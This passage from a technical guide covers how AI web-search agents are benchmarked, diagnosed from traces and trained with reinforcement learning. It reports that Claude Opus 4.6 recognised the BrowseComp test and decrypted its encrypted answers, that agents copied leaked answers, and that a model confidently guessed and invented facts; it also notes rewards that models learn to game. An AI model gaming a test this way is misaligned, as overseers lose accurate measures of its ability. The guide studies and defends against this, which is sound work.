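With $p = 0.6$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, the formula gives 82%, and the system needs only about 1.5 runs per question. If the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the result stays at 60%. The formula again assumes independent attempts, so the real gain will be smaller. Users could get this improvement themselves, so a score can reasonably include it as long as the developer reports the extra cost.

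According to Steel, AREX-2 also uses its own confidence to decide whether to keep researching, and it gets no feedback on whether its answer is correct. With that feedback, its 84.0% would be closer to a pass@k score.

### Subsets

A developer with a small budget may run only part of a test. *Bathys* warns that scores on a subset of BrowseComp are not directly comparable to scores on the full set. Even a random subset of 150 questions has a standard error of about four percentage points when the true score is 50%. *DAGent* (2026) uses 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, the version with a fixed library, split evenly into easy, medium and hard. This split can show which difficulty levels a method improves, but the average score depends on the mix of difficulty.

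Two papers can also use the same name for different subsets of a benchmark. *DAGent* tests on a text-only set of 103 GAIA questions, while the text-only set in *QREF* (2026) has 117. Each question is worth about one percentage point in both sets, and a reader who compares the two scores may be comparing results on different questions.

### When the answers are on the web

An agent taking the BrowseComp test can search the web for the test itself. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) lists academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues (discussion threads on a site for sharing code) among the places where answers leak. Researchers often print a sample question with its solution to explain their method, and some publish records of their test runs. An agent that searches for phrases from the question may find such a page and copy the answer. OpenAI encrypts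 the questions and answers it publishes, but Anthropic found cases where Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

Anthropic then improved its method of detecting such cases and corrected the scores of two models:

| Model | Setup | First score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | One agent | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% |
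| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One agent | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% |

The corrections are all under one point, too small to change the general picture of progress. But they are minimum figures, since they cover only what the new method detected, and Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent configuration of each model.

Anthropic corrected the single-agent scores by marking the flagged answers wrong, 3 for Opus 4.6 and 9 for Sonnet 4.6. This is strict, because the models might have found those answers without the leaks. For the teams, it blocked the leaked pages and ran the flagged questions again. Opus 4.6 still got 8 of its 11 questions right, and Sonnet 4.6 got 5 of 11. Sonnet 4.6, the weaker model, may have relied more on leaks, but 11 questions are too few to be sure.

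Answers can also leak into a model's training data. BrowseComp came out in April 2025. The training text for Opus 4.6 ran up to May 2025, but Anthropic gives Opus 5 a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, so papers and blog posts about the test had more than a year to accumulate. Hiding web pages during the test doesn't help if the model has memorised the answer.

In OpenRouter's tests, Opus 5 got only 11% or 12% of the questions right with a single search at a lower reasoning setting. It should have done much better if it had memorised most of the answers, so the result puts a rough limit on how much memorisation could have helped it. This doesn't rule out some memorisation, though, because a model might recall an answer only after finding a related page.

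### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence is a blocklist of pages or sites that the search and fetch tools do not return. Anthropic publishes the one it used for Opus 5 in the system card. A blocklist needs constant updating because new copies of the questions keep appearing, and it can't block a page that nobody has noticed. Blocking a whole site that hosts research papers would also remove evidence needed to answer some questions.

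Reviewing the traces afterwards catches some of what the blocklist misses. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions that models may answer with search tools, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript and flag any in which the model seemed to have found the answer on a page about the exam. People checked the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases. If traces average 200,000 tokens, reading all 1,266 BrowseComp traces once with Claude Haiku 4.5 costs about $250. The reviewer can miss cases, though. A later check of the exam found three more and lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

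Replacing the live web with a fixed library, as BrowseComp-Plus does, makes results reproducible (*CAFE*, 2026). *CORE* (2026) also uses BrowseComp-Wikipedia, which has 232 questions and about 6.1 million articles from a copy of Wikipedia dated 1 November 2023. The copy is older than BrowseComp, so it can't contain leaked answers, although a model may still have memorised them.

Searching a library instead of the live web makes the test narrower. BrowseComp-Plus keeps 830 of the original questions and BrowseComp-Wikipedia only 232. A library may also be easier to search than the web. BrowseComp-Plus has only about 120 documents per question, and its makers chose all of them with the questions in mind. In another version, agents search for the same answers in ClimbMix, a web collection of 400 billion tokens that other people built without the test in mind. None of these versions tests how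 an agent copes with dead links or pages that change.

Writing fresh questions is the strongest defence, because nobody can have leaked or memorised the answers. In computer security, for example, ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that models had seen the old flaws in training, so it built a new version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, and Sol scored 5.5%. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, so exposure may not explain the whole drop.

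Fresh questions take a lot of work, though, including hours of testing in BrowseComp's case, and scores on them can't be compared with older scores. The questions also go stale once published. xbench-DeepSearch, a Chinese test of 100 questions, has had at least two versions, which researchers label 2505 and 2510. A test's maker can instead keep the questions secret, but then outsiders can't check the answer key or repeat the test.

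### Other short-answer tests

| Test | Size | Design | Recent high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | One obscure fact that fits several conditions | 91.5% for one agent, 93.6% for ten |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 289 | The same idea on the Chinese web, in 11 domains | At least 75.0% |
| GAIA | 466 | Practical tasks for an assistant, at three levels of difficulty | No score in the launch tables for GPT-6 Astra or the system card contents for Claude Opus 5 |
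| DeepSearchQA | 900 | Complete lists of answers, in 17 fields | 92.5% (F1) in February 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 2,500 | Expert questions in many disciplines | 74.2% |

GAIA, released in 2023, is the oldest of these tests. Its questions combine reasoning, browsing and using files. People could answer about 92% of them, so GAIA measured whether AI could do tasks that people find easy. In contrast, most people who tried BrowseComp failed. Developers still use GAIA to test research prototypes, but it has largely disappeared from the results tables published with new frontier models.

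The BrowseComp-ZH score comes from *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), where Alibaba's model came second in the comparison. The same model scored 64.1% on the English test. According to *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), the makers of BrowseComp-ZH also started from short, checkable answers and wrote questions to fit them. BrowseComp-ZH has 289 questions, so a score of 75% has a standard error of 2.5 points, and small differences are even less reliable than on BrowseComp.

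Haas and Basu Mallick (2025) announced DeepSearchQA in *Build with Gemini Deep Research* in December, together with a new version of Google's agent. Its questions ask for complete lists, unlike BrowseComp's, so the grader has to penalise both missing and extra items. If the full list has 20 items and the agent returns 18, of which 15 are right, precision is 15/18, recall is 15/20, and F1 is 2 × 15 / (18 + 20) = 79%.

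Google reported 66.1% for its own agent at launch, and Anthropic reported 92.5% for Opus 4.6 two months later. These figures probably can't be compared, because Anthropic's is an F1 score and Google's appears to be the share of questions with a completely correct list. An agent that missed one item in every twenty-item list would have an average F1 of about 97% but no completely correct lists.

Seal-0 tests agents on questions for which a web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. These questions are probably closer to ordinary research than BrowseComp puzzles, in which the evidence is hard to find but usually consistent.

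### What is left to measure near the ceiling

GPT-6 Astra scores 91.5% on BrowseComp, which means it gets about 108 of the 1,266 questions wrong. Some of those failures may be due to errors in the answer key. If 3% of the questions had a wrong or ambiguous answer, that would be 38 questions, equal to about a third of the failures. Nobody has published a full audit of the key, so it isn't clear how far above 91.5% a perfect agent would score. BrowseComp can still distinguish weak agents from strong ones, but it can no longer rank the strongest.

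It also measures weak models poorly. In *CAFE*, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 6.8% on BrowseComp-Plus with a standard training method and 7.7% with the paper's new one. That is a gain of about seven questions out of 830, roughly what chance could produce. Developers of small models need easier questions to tell whether their methods work.

Leading models' scores still differ more on harder subjects. In OpenAI's September table, the three models compared with Astra on BrowseComp score within about four points of it. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, and Anthropic's November announcement gave 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. But that exam depends heavily on expert knowledge and reasoning, so it is a weaker test of searching.

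Cost is another useful measure once scores are close. According to Steel, Claude Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by about three points while using roughly a fifth of the tokens, and the efficiency gain is arguably the more important result. A developer can combine cost and accuracy by putting a price $W$ on a wrong answer. A system that costs $c$ per question and is right with probability $p$ then has an expected cost of

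$$c + (1-p)\,W$$

In OpenRouter's test with Perplexity's search and 25 turns, Claude Opus 5 cost $0.99 per question and was right 89.0% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.50 and was right 82.4% of the time. If the cost of wrong answers is included, the two models cost the same when a wrong answer costs about $7.40, and Opus 5 is cheaper when a wrong answer costs more than that.

BrowseComp also gives a score of zero to both a wrong answer and an admission of failure, so a model loses no points by guessing. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall.

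Suppose agent A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 91 right. Agent B gets 89 right and 3 wrong, and reports that it couldn't find answers to the other 8. BrowseComp would rank A first, 91 to 89. If the grader takes off one point for each wrong answer, B scores higher, 86 to 82. Most people who have to act on the answers would prefer B, because 3% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 9% of A's.

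## Finding where a run went wrong

A final score combines every kind of failure into one number. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, tested two open models that got almost the same score on BrowseComp-Plus, 69.2% for Kimi K2.6 and 68.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. When Kimi gave a wrong answer, it had usually found a document with the right one. In at least half of its failures, DeepSeek never found such a document. Better searching would therefore help DeepSeek much more than Kimi. A developer can learn this only from the traces, which are full records of the models' reasoning, tool calls and tool results.

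### Reading a trace

The quickest check is to list the pages that contain the answer and see how far each one got. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) sorts failures in this way:

- In a retrieval failure, none of those pages appears in any search result. One agent answered "Santiago" when the answer was Boston, and it had never been shown a page that could have corrected it.
- In a selection failure, the page appears but the agent doesn't open it. In a question about a mosque, three of the four useful pages were in the results, but the agent opened a list of the largest mosques and gave the wrong one.
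- In a synthesis failure, the agent opens the right page and still answers wrongly. One agent read a page containing the answer, "Red", and replied "white".

This shows where the evidence stopped but not why. An agent that answers "Freiburg" to the Carpathia question may never have seen a page on Wilhelm Werner's birthplace, which makes it a retrieval failure. But the agent went wrong when it searched for the surname alone and accepted the first captain who fitted.

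To find the mistake, the reader has to look for the first unsupported claim that later steps rely on. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, had experts do this for 2,790 runs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One question describes a snooker match by its scoring breaks, the year the loser turned professional and the referee's career, and asks for the total points. The run went like this:

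| Stage | What the agent did | The experts' label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tried several events, then settled on the 2021 UK Championship final | Error: it had not checked the conditions |
| 2 | Collected the scores of that match | No error |
| 3 | Called the match a strong candidate and looked up when Zhao Xintong turned professional | Error: Zhao won, and the condition is about the loser |
| 4–6 | Searched for the month in which the referee gained international status | No error |
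| 7 | Found no month, but counted Zhao's date as meeting the condition about the loser | Error |
| 8 | Finished on the same match | Error |

Most of the language models that audited this run marked only stage 7, where the contradiction is easy to see. Fixing that stage wouldn't have saved the run, because the agent would still have been studying the wrong match. The run needed fixing at stage 1, where the agent should have compared the match with every condition.

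Failed searches and abandoned leads are a normal part of research, and the experts didn't count them as errors. They marked errors in only 2.9% of the retrieval stages, compared with 60.5% of the stages in which the agent chose between candidates and 51.8% of those in which it wrote its answer. A developer with little time should therefore start with the stages where the agent chooses a candidate or writes its answer.

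### System errors and task errors

Reading traces by hand is slow, so Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 label them, using categories based on a sample that people had read. The categories separate system errors, in which a tool call fails or uses the wrong tool, from task errors, in which the calls work but the research goes badly.

The short-answer tests used two models, GPT-5-mini and the open model MiroThinker-30B, on 100 tasks each from BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH and xbench-DeepSearch and on 103 from GAIA. The system errors come only from MiroThinker's runs. A program extracted each tool call with the reasoning behind it, and GPT-5 judged whether the call matched the reasoning.

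| | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 4,666 | 6,170 | 4,362 | 4,376 |
| Malformed call | 26 | 19 | 37 | 38 |
| Tool that doesn't exist | 109 | 70 | 232 | 236 |
| Wrong tool for the job | 506 | 712 | 2,390 | 1,019 |
| Irrelevant or garbled query | 114 | 42 | 349 | 37 |
| Page that blocks automated readers | 392 | 437 | 30 | 268 |
| Dead link or unreadable format | 5 | 9 | 100 | 15 |
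| Other | 10 | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| Steps without a system error | 75.1% | 78.8% | 27.9% | 62.8% |
| Tasks answered correctly | 17% | 42% | 63% | 73% |

The share of error-free steps is a poor guide to success. On GAIA, the model solved 63% of the tasks although only 28% of steps were free of error, while on BrowseComp it solved 17% with 75% of steps free of error. Most system errors take little work to recover from. A typical one is pasting a web address into the search engine instead of the page reader, which wastes a step. Malformed calls make up only 120 of the 19,574 steps.

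The GAIA figure may also be too harsh. Yu and colleagues describe an agent with two tools, search and fetch, but the judge's instructions list seven, including tools for Wikipedia and archived pages. If the agent had only two, the judge may have penalised it for not using tools it didn't have.

For task errors, GPT-5 read the whole run. Each cell gives the number of runs for MiroThinker first and GPT-5-mini second:

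| | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 17 / 14 | 45 / 27 | 64 / 53 | 72 / 19 |
| Ignored evidence it had found | 12 / 2 | 8 / 1 | 12 / 1 | 18 / 2 |
| Skimmed snippets without opening pages | 17 / 20 | 9 / 14 | 5 / 4 | 3 / 0 |
| Stopped early | 4 / 20 | 1 / 38 | 12 / 41 | 1 / 75 |
| Stuck on an irrelevant trail | 9 / 3 | 8 / 0 | 7 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
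| Ineffective queries | 47 / 41 | 25 / 20 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Correct answers | 17% / 15% | 42% / 29% | 63% / 56% | 73% / 41% |

GPT-5-mini's most common failure was stopping early on every test except BrowseComp, where poor queries were more common. MiroThinker rarely stopped early. It kept searching with poor queries on the two BrowseComp tests, and on xbench-DeepSearch it usually failed by overlooking evidence it already had. A larger budget might help GPT-5-mini if the harness also made it continue, but it would do little for MiroThinker.

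For reports, Yu and colleagues ran two research harnesses on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench. They paired Open Deep Research with GPT-5, and Step Deep Research with the smaller Step-3.5-Flash. A report could have more than one error:

| | Open Deep Research | Step Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 44 | 13 |
| Drifted from the user's goal | 51 | 7 |
| Invented content | 25 | 80 |
| Neglected contradictions or leaned on one source | 10 | 23 |

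Because the model and the harness changed together, the study can't show which of them caused the difference.

One of the reports is about whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year measurably affects its region. It quotes two rates, 0.0114 and 0.005 jobs per departing seat, and estimates 1,560 jobs for 500,000 seats, but those rates would give 5,700 and 2,500 jobs. The report also gives precise figures from several studies that the agent couldn't open. A reader could catch the arithmetic error from the report alone, but would need the trace to learn that the agent hadn't read those studies.

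### Whether the judge found errors or only wrong answers

Yu and colleagues point out that models with more error-free runs also answer more questions correctly, and take this as support for their categories. But the two measures are suspiciously close. In seven of the eight combinations of model and test, the share of error-free runs is within five percentage points of accuracy, and for MiroThinker on BrowseComp both are 17%.

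The published instructions for the judge include the correct answer and define success as retrieving everything needed to match it. The judge can therefore mark a run as failed without finding any fault in it, then pick a plausible label. The instructions have no category for ignored evidence or skimming, so they can't be the exact version that produced the counts.

The exception is GPT-5-mini on xbench-DeepSearch, where 41% of answers were correct but the judge found only 19% of runs free of error. At least 22 runs reached the right answer and still got an error label, nearly all of them probably for stopping early. In this case, the judge was evidently not just labeling runs by whether their answers were correct.

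The experts who worked with Wang and colleagues found errors in 36.9% of successful runs and 97.3% of failed ones. In one successful run, the agent had to identify a history essay whose author gave seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad. A sub-agent reported that the historian Alexis Peri met this condition, but the trace contains no searches supporting the claim. The lead agent repeated the claim as verified, and the essay title it gave was correct. Several of the auditing models marked no errors in this run, apparently because the answer was correct.

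These auditors were also bad at finding where a run first went wrong. Given the question and the full trace, GPT-5.4 found the first error in 14.9% of 1,000 test runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11.3%. Wang and colleagues then built an auditor that lists the agent's claims, checks what supports each one, and traces which later steps depend on it. This raised the figures to 20.8% and 24.1%, still far too low to replace a human reader.

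*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a way to test a judge before relying on it: insert one known fault into each correct run, then compare how often the judge flags the faulty runs and their clean originals. In a simulated support desk, a small judge flagged 45% of the runs whose fault hadn't changed the outcome, but it also flagged about 40% of the clean originals, so it barely distinguished the two.

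In the study by Yu and colleagues, the contrast between models is probably more reliable than the exact counts. The answer key shows that a run failed, but not that it failed by stopping early, so the counts depend on a judge's labels, and the same judge labelled both models. But the agents are small or date from 2025, so the mix of errors in current frontier models may be quite different.

### Where failures begin

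Liu and Zhu classify failed runs using the human labels in BrowseComp-Plus, which mark the documents sufficient to derive each answer. They call a failure a retrieval gap if the run retrieved none of these documents, and a utilization gap otherwise. They use a language model judge only to check the final answer. For five of their six open models, retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of the failures.

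Liu and Zhu's runs also show why longer searches often fail to help. Agents found most of their useful evidence early, and the unsuccessful runs continued for a long time without finding the rest. Liu and Zhu estimate that a cap of 20 searches would have kept, at best, 86% to 92% of the correct answers, depending on the model.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EMBERS*, seem to reach a different result. They read 384 failed runs from three research agents, looking for the earliest error that the agent never corrected. In 65.6% of the runs, that error was in how the agent formulated its subquestions. In 24.2% it was in the search, and in 10.2% it was in the final reasoning. A common mistake was to leave a necessary condition out of a subquestion.

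The two results are compatible. An agent that drops a condition searches for the wrong thing and never retrieves the right document, so Liu and Zhu count the failure as a retrieval gap. A better search engine might fix some of these runs, but checking each subquestion against the original question is easier.

### Whether the agent had enough evidence, used it, and declined when it should

An agent can also fail by answering when it should have admitted that it found nothing. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Renhang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) measures this with WebDetective, a set of 200 questions on a modified copy of Wikipedia.

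The questions, such as "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?", are short and contain no clues about the route to the answer. The copy hides each name in the chain until the agent visits the page before it. For this question, the agent has to find Kane's brother Chad, then Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then her husband Graham.

Because the chain of facts is known, the test can check whether the agent had enough evidence. Each fact counts if the agent visited the page for it or if the model can supply it from memory when asked separately. The agent also passes if it found another valid route to the answer.

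Let $S$ be the questions for which the agent had enough evidence and $I$ the rest. It attempts the questions $A$, gets $C$ of them right and declines the questions $N$. The test then scores the use of evidence and the decision to decline:

$$\text{use} = \frac{2\,|C \cap S|}{|A| + |S|} \qquad\qquad \text{declining} = \frac{2\,|N \cap I|}{|N| + |I|}$$

Both are F1 scores. An agent that barely searched and then declined almost every question would score well on declining, so the test also has a combined score, which multiplies the average of the two by the share of questions for which the agent had enough evidence. Song and colleagues tested 25 models from 2025, including these four:

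| Model | Had enough evidence | Use | Declining | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 49.6% | 8.9% | 50.5% |
| Grok-4 | 74.0% | 56.2% | 37.6% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 72.5% | 24.2% | 6.6% | 21.5% |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 54.5% | 19.5% | 54.0% | 13.5% |

GPT-5 and Grok-4 were equally accurate, but Grok-4 was much better at recognising when it lacked evidence. Based on its scores, GPT-5 declined to answer about 3 of the 200 questions, although it lacked the evidence for 42. Qwen had enough evidence almost as often as Grok-4 but got fewer than half as many answers right, so better searching probably wouldn't improve its accuracy much.

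When a model fails despite having enough evidence, Song and colleagues ask it again, giving it only the relevant pages it had visited. If it now answers correctly, the clutter of the long run had misled it. If it still fails, it can't combine the facts even without the clutter. On average, failure to combine the facts was more common, but GPT-5 was more often misled by clutter.

The test limited each run to 32,000 tokens of context, so current agents may use their evidence better. Hiding names on Wikipedia pages is also artificial, because an ordinary search would find Kane's father at once.

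Commercial research agents also have trouble declining questions that have no answer. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, gave six agents 25 answerable questions and 25 that they had altered so that no answer existed. Gemini's agent declined none of the unanswerable questions. Salesforce's declined 80% of them, but it got none of the answerable ones right. The questions were chosen to be difficult, so the results exaggerate how often these failures happen in ordinary use.

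### From symptom to remedy

A single failed run may be bad luck, so it helps to run the question a few more times first. WebSailor, one of the agents in the *EMBERS* study, answered 18.3% of the questions on one test correctly in a single run, but only 6% correctly in every one of its three runs.

The next step is to set aside the runs that ended without an answer, because they have their own cause. For the others, the developer finds out how far the needed pages got and then looks for the first unsupported claim. After a few dozen failures, it is usually clear which row of the table to work on first. The developer should then test the fix on questions they haven't studied.

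| Symptom in the trace | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends without an answer | Full context window or step limit | Compaction, and a prompt to answer before the limit |
| The same tool error comes back | Unclear tool descriptions, or a blocked page | Error messages that name the right tool; another source for the page |
| The needed page never appears, and the queries barely change | Ineffective queries | Search for the rarest condition and require a new angle after a failure; then try a better retriever |
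| The needed page appears, but the agent doesn't open it | Skimming | Longer snippets, and a rule to open pages before answering |
| The agent opened the page but answered wrongly | Clutter, or weak reasoning | Ask again with only the needed pages; if that works, shorten the context, and if not, try a stronger model |
| Every search concerns a candidate that fails a condition | Early commitment | Check all conditions before pursuing a candidate, and keep a list of rejected ones |
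| The agent stops while a condition has no source | Stopping early | Require a source for every condition |
| The agent answers without evidence | No accepted way to decline | Allow "not found", and penalise wrong answers in testing |
| The cited page doesn't support the claim | Wrong citation if another page in the trace supports it, otherwise invention | Correct the citation, or delete the claim |
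| The report omits something the user asked for | Goal drift | Keep the request word for word in the context and check the draft against it |

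## Training a model to search

Training changes the model's parameters, whereas most other fixes for a failing agent change its prompt, tools or harness. Through training, the model learns to check a candidate answer or open a page without being instructed to.

### When training is worth it

Most developers should start with a strong general model and a good harness. Hsu and colleagues gained 18 points on a sample of questions by changing two settings in a keyword search engine, which is far less work than training a model. Training makes more sense for developers who have a very large number of questions, must keep documents on their own machines, or work with specialised sources that general models search badly.

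Suppose training costs $50,000, a general model costs $0.50 per question and the trained model costs $0.05. If the two are equally accurate, training pays for itself after about 111,000 questions. But a small trained model is usually less accurate on hard questions. In OpenRouter's test, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 82.4% of BrowseComp questions correctly at $0.50 each. DR Tulu 2, a small open model from December 2026, scores 44.6%. With that accuracy gap, the saving of $0.45 per question disappears once a wrong answer costs more than about $1.20. This figure is rough because the harnesses differed, and the gap is probably smaller on easier questions.

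There are two main ways to train a search agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example traces. This quickly teaches it the correct form of a tool call, but Li and colleagues, in their survey of training methods, point out a weakness. During training every step follows a correct history, while in use the model has to continue from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning gives it practice at recovering from a bad search, and it needs no example traces, only questions, answers and a reliable way to check them. Many developers use a small amount of fine-tuning first, so that the model can at least call its tools, and then run this loop:

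1. Make questions that require searching.
2. Write a check for each answer.
3. Connect the model to a search engine or a local library.
4. Let the model attempt each question several times.
5. Score the attempts and adjust the parameters towards the better ones.
6. Repeat with more questions.

### Making the questions

A useful training question is one the model can't answer from memory or from a single page. Test makers write such questions by hand, starting from the answer, but training takes thousands, so developers automate the writing.

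Huawei's *SearchArt* (2026) starts by picking subjects that have few links in a graph of Wikipedia entities and that the model probably knows little about. It uses random walks from each one to check whether its surroundings are rich enough for a long question. An agent then searches the web for related people, events and places, adds them to the graph, looks for gaps and searches again. The system merges entries that refer to the same thing under different names.

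Next it samples small pieces of the graph and ranks them by difficulty. One measure is the average number of links per entity, which for a piece with $|V|$ entities and $|E|$ links is

$$\frac{2|E|}{|V|}$$

The chain from Carpathia to U-55 to Wilhelm Werner to Apolda has four entities and three links, so it scores 1.5. *SearchArt* also counts how deep and how wide the piece is. It counts how widely the evidence is spread too, because a complicated piece still makes an easy question if one web page contains all of it.

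Obscuring the clues in a question can make it harder without changing its answer. "Where was the commander of SM U-55 on 17 July 1918 born?" takes one or two searches. Replacing the boat's name and the date with "the submarine that sank the RMS Carpathia" adds a step, and replacing the ship's name with a description of its most famous voyage adds another. But a clue that is too vague can give the question more than one correct answer. "Who commanded U-55 in the summer of 1918?" has two, because Alexander Weiss replaced Werner as commander on 9 August. A program that obscures thousands of clues will produce many such questions, and training on them can penalise the model for a correct answer.

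*SearchArt* filters its questions in stages. A baseline model first tries to answer each question by reasoning alone, then with tools. A strong agent then produces traces for training. Questions that the baseline answers from memory are useless for teaching it to search, and the strong agent's trace is evidence that the answer can be found.

Difficulty matters because of how reinforcement learning works. In a common version, the model attempts a question $k$ times, and the trainer compares each attempt's reward with the average of the group:

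$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j$$

Training makes the choices in attempt $i$ more likely when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

If the model succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $k$ independent attempts at a question, the chance that some attempts succeed and others fail is $1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$. For eight attempts this is 99% at $p = 0.5$ but only 15% at $p = 0.02$, so most of the computation on very hard questions is wasted. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) is about reusing questions whose attempts all got the same reward. A simpler approach is to sort questions by how often the current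 model answers them correctly and train on those in the middle of the range.

### Rewards for short and long answers

For a short answer, the reward that takes the least compute is exact match, which is 1 if the answer equals the key and 0 otherwise. It is hard to cheat, but it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. If the key is "Apolda" and the model writes "Apolda, Thuringia", the reward is 0. An F1 score over words would be 0.67, because one of the answer's two words is right and none are missing. A language model can judge whether the two answers mean the same thing, but this takes an extra call for each attempt, and some verdicts are wrong.

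Exact-match rewards also teach the model to guess, because a wrong answer scores the same as no answer, as in BrowseComp's scoring. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and no answer earns 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Developers can set this threshold by choosing the penalty. Many open agents probably answer too readily because they were trained without a penalty.

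A reward given only at the end doesn't show which of a hundred searches helped. Some developers add rewards for individual steps, and *SearchArt* combines a reward for the outcome with one for the process. Step rewards speed up learning when they are accurate, but otherwise the model learns to produce steps that score well whether or not they help.

Long reports have no answer key, so their rewards come from rubrics. *DR Tulu: Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research* (2025) describes the first version of the Allen Institute for AI's research agent. The institute fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, then trained it with rubric rewards on long answers. During training, the trainer updated the rubrics using information from the agent's searches and differences between the model's own answers.

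These updates help because the model learns only from differences between attempts. In the market study for a translation app, the criterion for phone adoption figures stops separating the eight drafts once all of them contain figures for all twenty countries. A new criterion about warnings would separate them if only three include a warning that a language figure measures something else. The new information also lets the judge check facts that the rubric's author didn't know.

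Any bias in the judge becomes part of the reward. A preference for long reports is a minor problem in a leaderboard, but over thousands of training updates it can produce a model that writes long reports.

### Why trainers leave retrieved text out of the loss

A trace mixes text that the model wrote with text that the tools returned. The trainer should adjust the model only for its own text, and the reason follows from the probability of a run. If $a_t$ is what the model writes at step $t$, $o_t$ is what the tool returns and $h_t$ is the history before the step, the logarithm of that probability is

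$$\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) + \sum_t \log P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear only in the first sum. The second describes the search engine and the web, which don't change when the model does, so it vanishes when the trainer differentiates with respect to $\theta$. What remains is an update of the form

$$\sum_{i} A_i \sum_{n} m_{i,n}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_{i,n} \mid x_{i,<n})$$

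where $x_{i,n}$ is the $n$-th token of attempt $i$, and the mask $m_{i,n}$ is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for everything else.

Without the mask on retrieved tokens, a successful run would also train the model to predict the web pages it read, and a failed run would train it to assign them lower probability. Retrieved tokens would make up most of the update. If each step adds 4,000 tokens and the model wrote 500 of them, seven eighths of the tokens it trained on would be text it didn't write. With the mask, the model still reads the retrieved text, since every later choice depends on it.

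### Search-R1, the early model of the method

Search-R1 (Jin et al., 2025) applies these methods in their simplest form. The model writes its reasoning and then puts a query between search tags. The harness pauses the model, runs the query on a copy of Wikipedia and inserts the top passages between information tags. The model then reasons further and either searches again or puts its answer between answer tags.

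Jin and colleagues rewarded the model only for an exact match on the final answer and gave it no example searches to copy. The questions came from two existing sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the trainer left the retrieved passages out of the loss.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way averaged about 43% on seven sets of questions, compared with about 30% for a model of the same size that searched once before answering. When Jin and colleagues removed the mask, the average fell to about 34%, erasing most of the gain. These were short factual questions with answers in Wikipedia, much easier than BrowseComp's, but many open projects adopted the design.

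### DR Tulu 2 and its local copy of the web

Agents for harder questions search far more. A single attempt often takes over 100 searches, and a whole training run about 10 million, according to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (1 December 2026). At Anthropic's price of $10 per thousand searches, a run's searches would cost $100,000. Bulk search services are much cheaper, and Ai2 paid around $5,000 per run for the first DR Tulu. Rate limits also slow training. If a service allows 300 requests a second, 10 million searches take at least nine hours, however many GPUs the trainer adds.

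Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, move the searching to a local library with a system called DR-Anything. It works from a collection of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or user queries:

1. A research agent starts from a seed and explores the collection, gathering facts that the trainee will later have to find.
2. The agent writes a question based on those facts, together with criteria for checking the answer.
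3. The system predicts the queries that an agent is likely to try on that question.
4. It runs those queries on the live web once, downloads the pages and adds them to the library.
5. The model trains on the questions and searches only the library.

The third step makes the library resemble the web. An agent that searches for "Werner U-boat commander born" should find Herbert Werner of Freiburg, because the real search engine would return him. If the library contained only the pages needed for the right answer, the model would never practice rejecting the wrong captain.

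Chen and colleagues built three such environments, covering general web search, company financial filings and scientific literature. They compared a model trained in them with one trained on live search, and tested both on the live web:

| Training | Live-web accuracy | Search fees | Waiting for searches, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | None | None |
| Live web | 35.4% | $4,548 | 186 seconds |
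| Simulation | 38.2% | $17.52 | 0.8 seconds |

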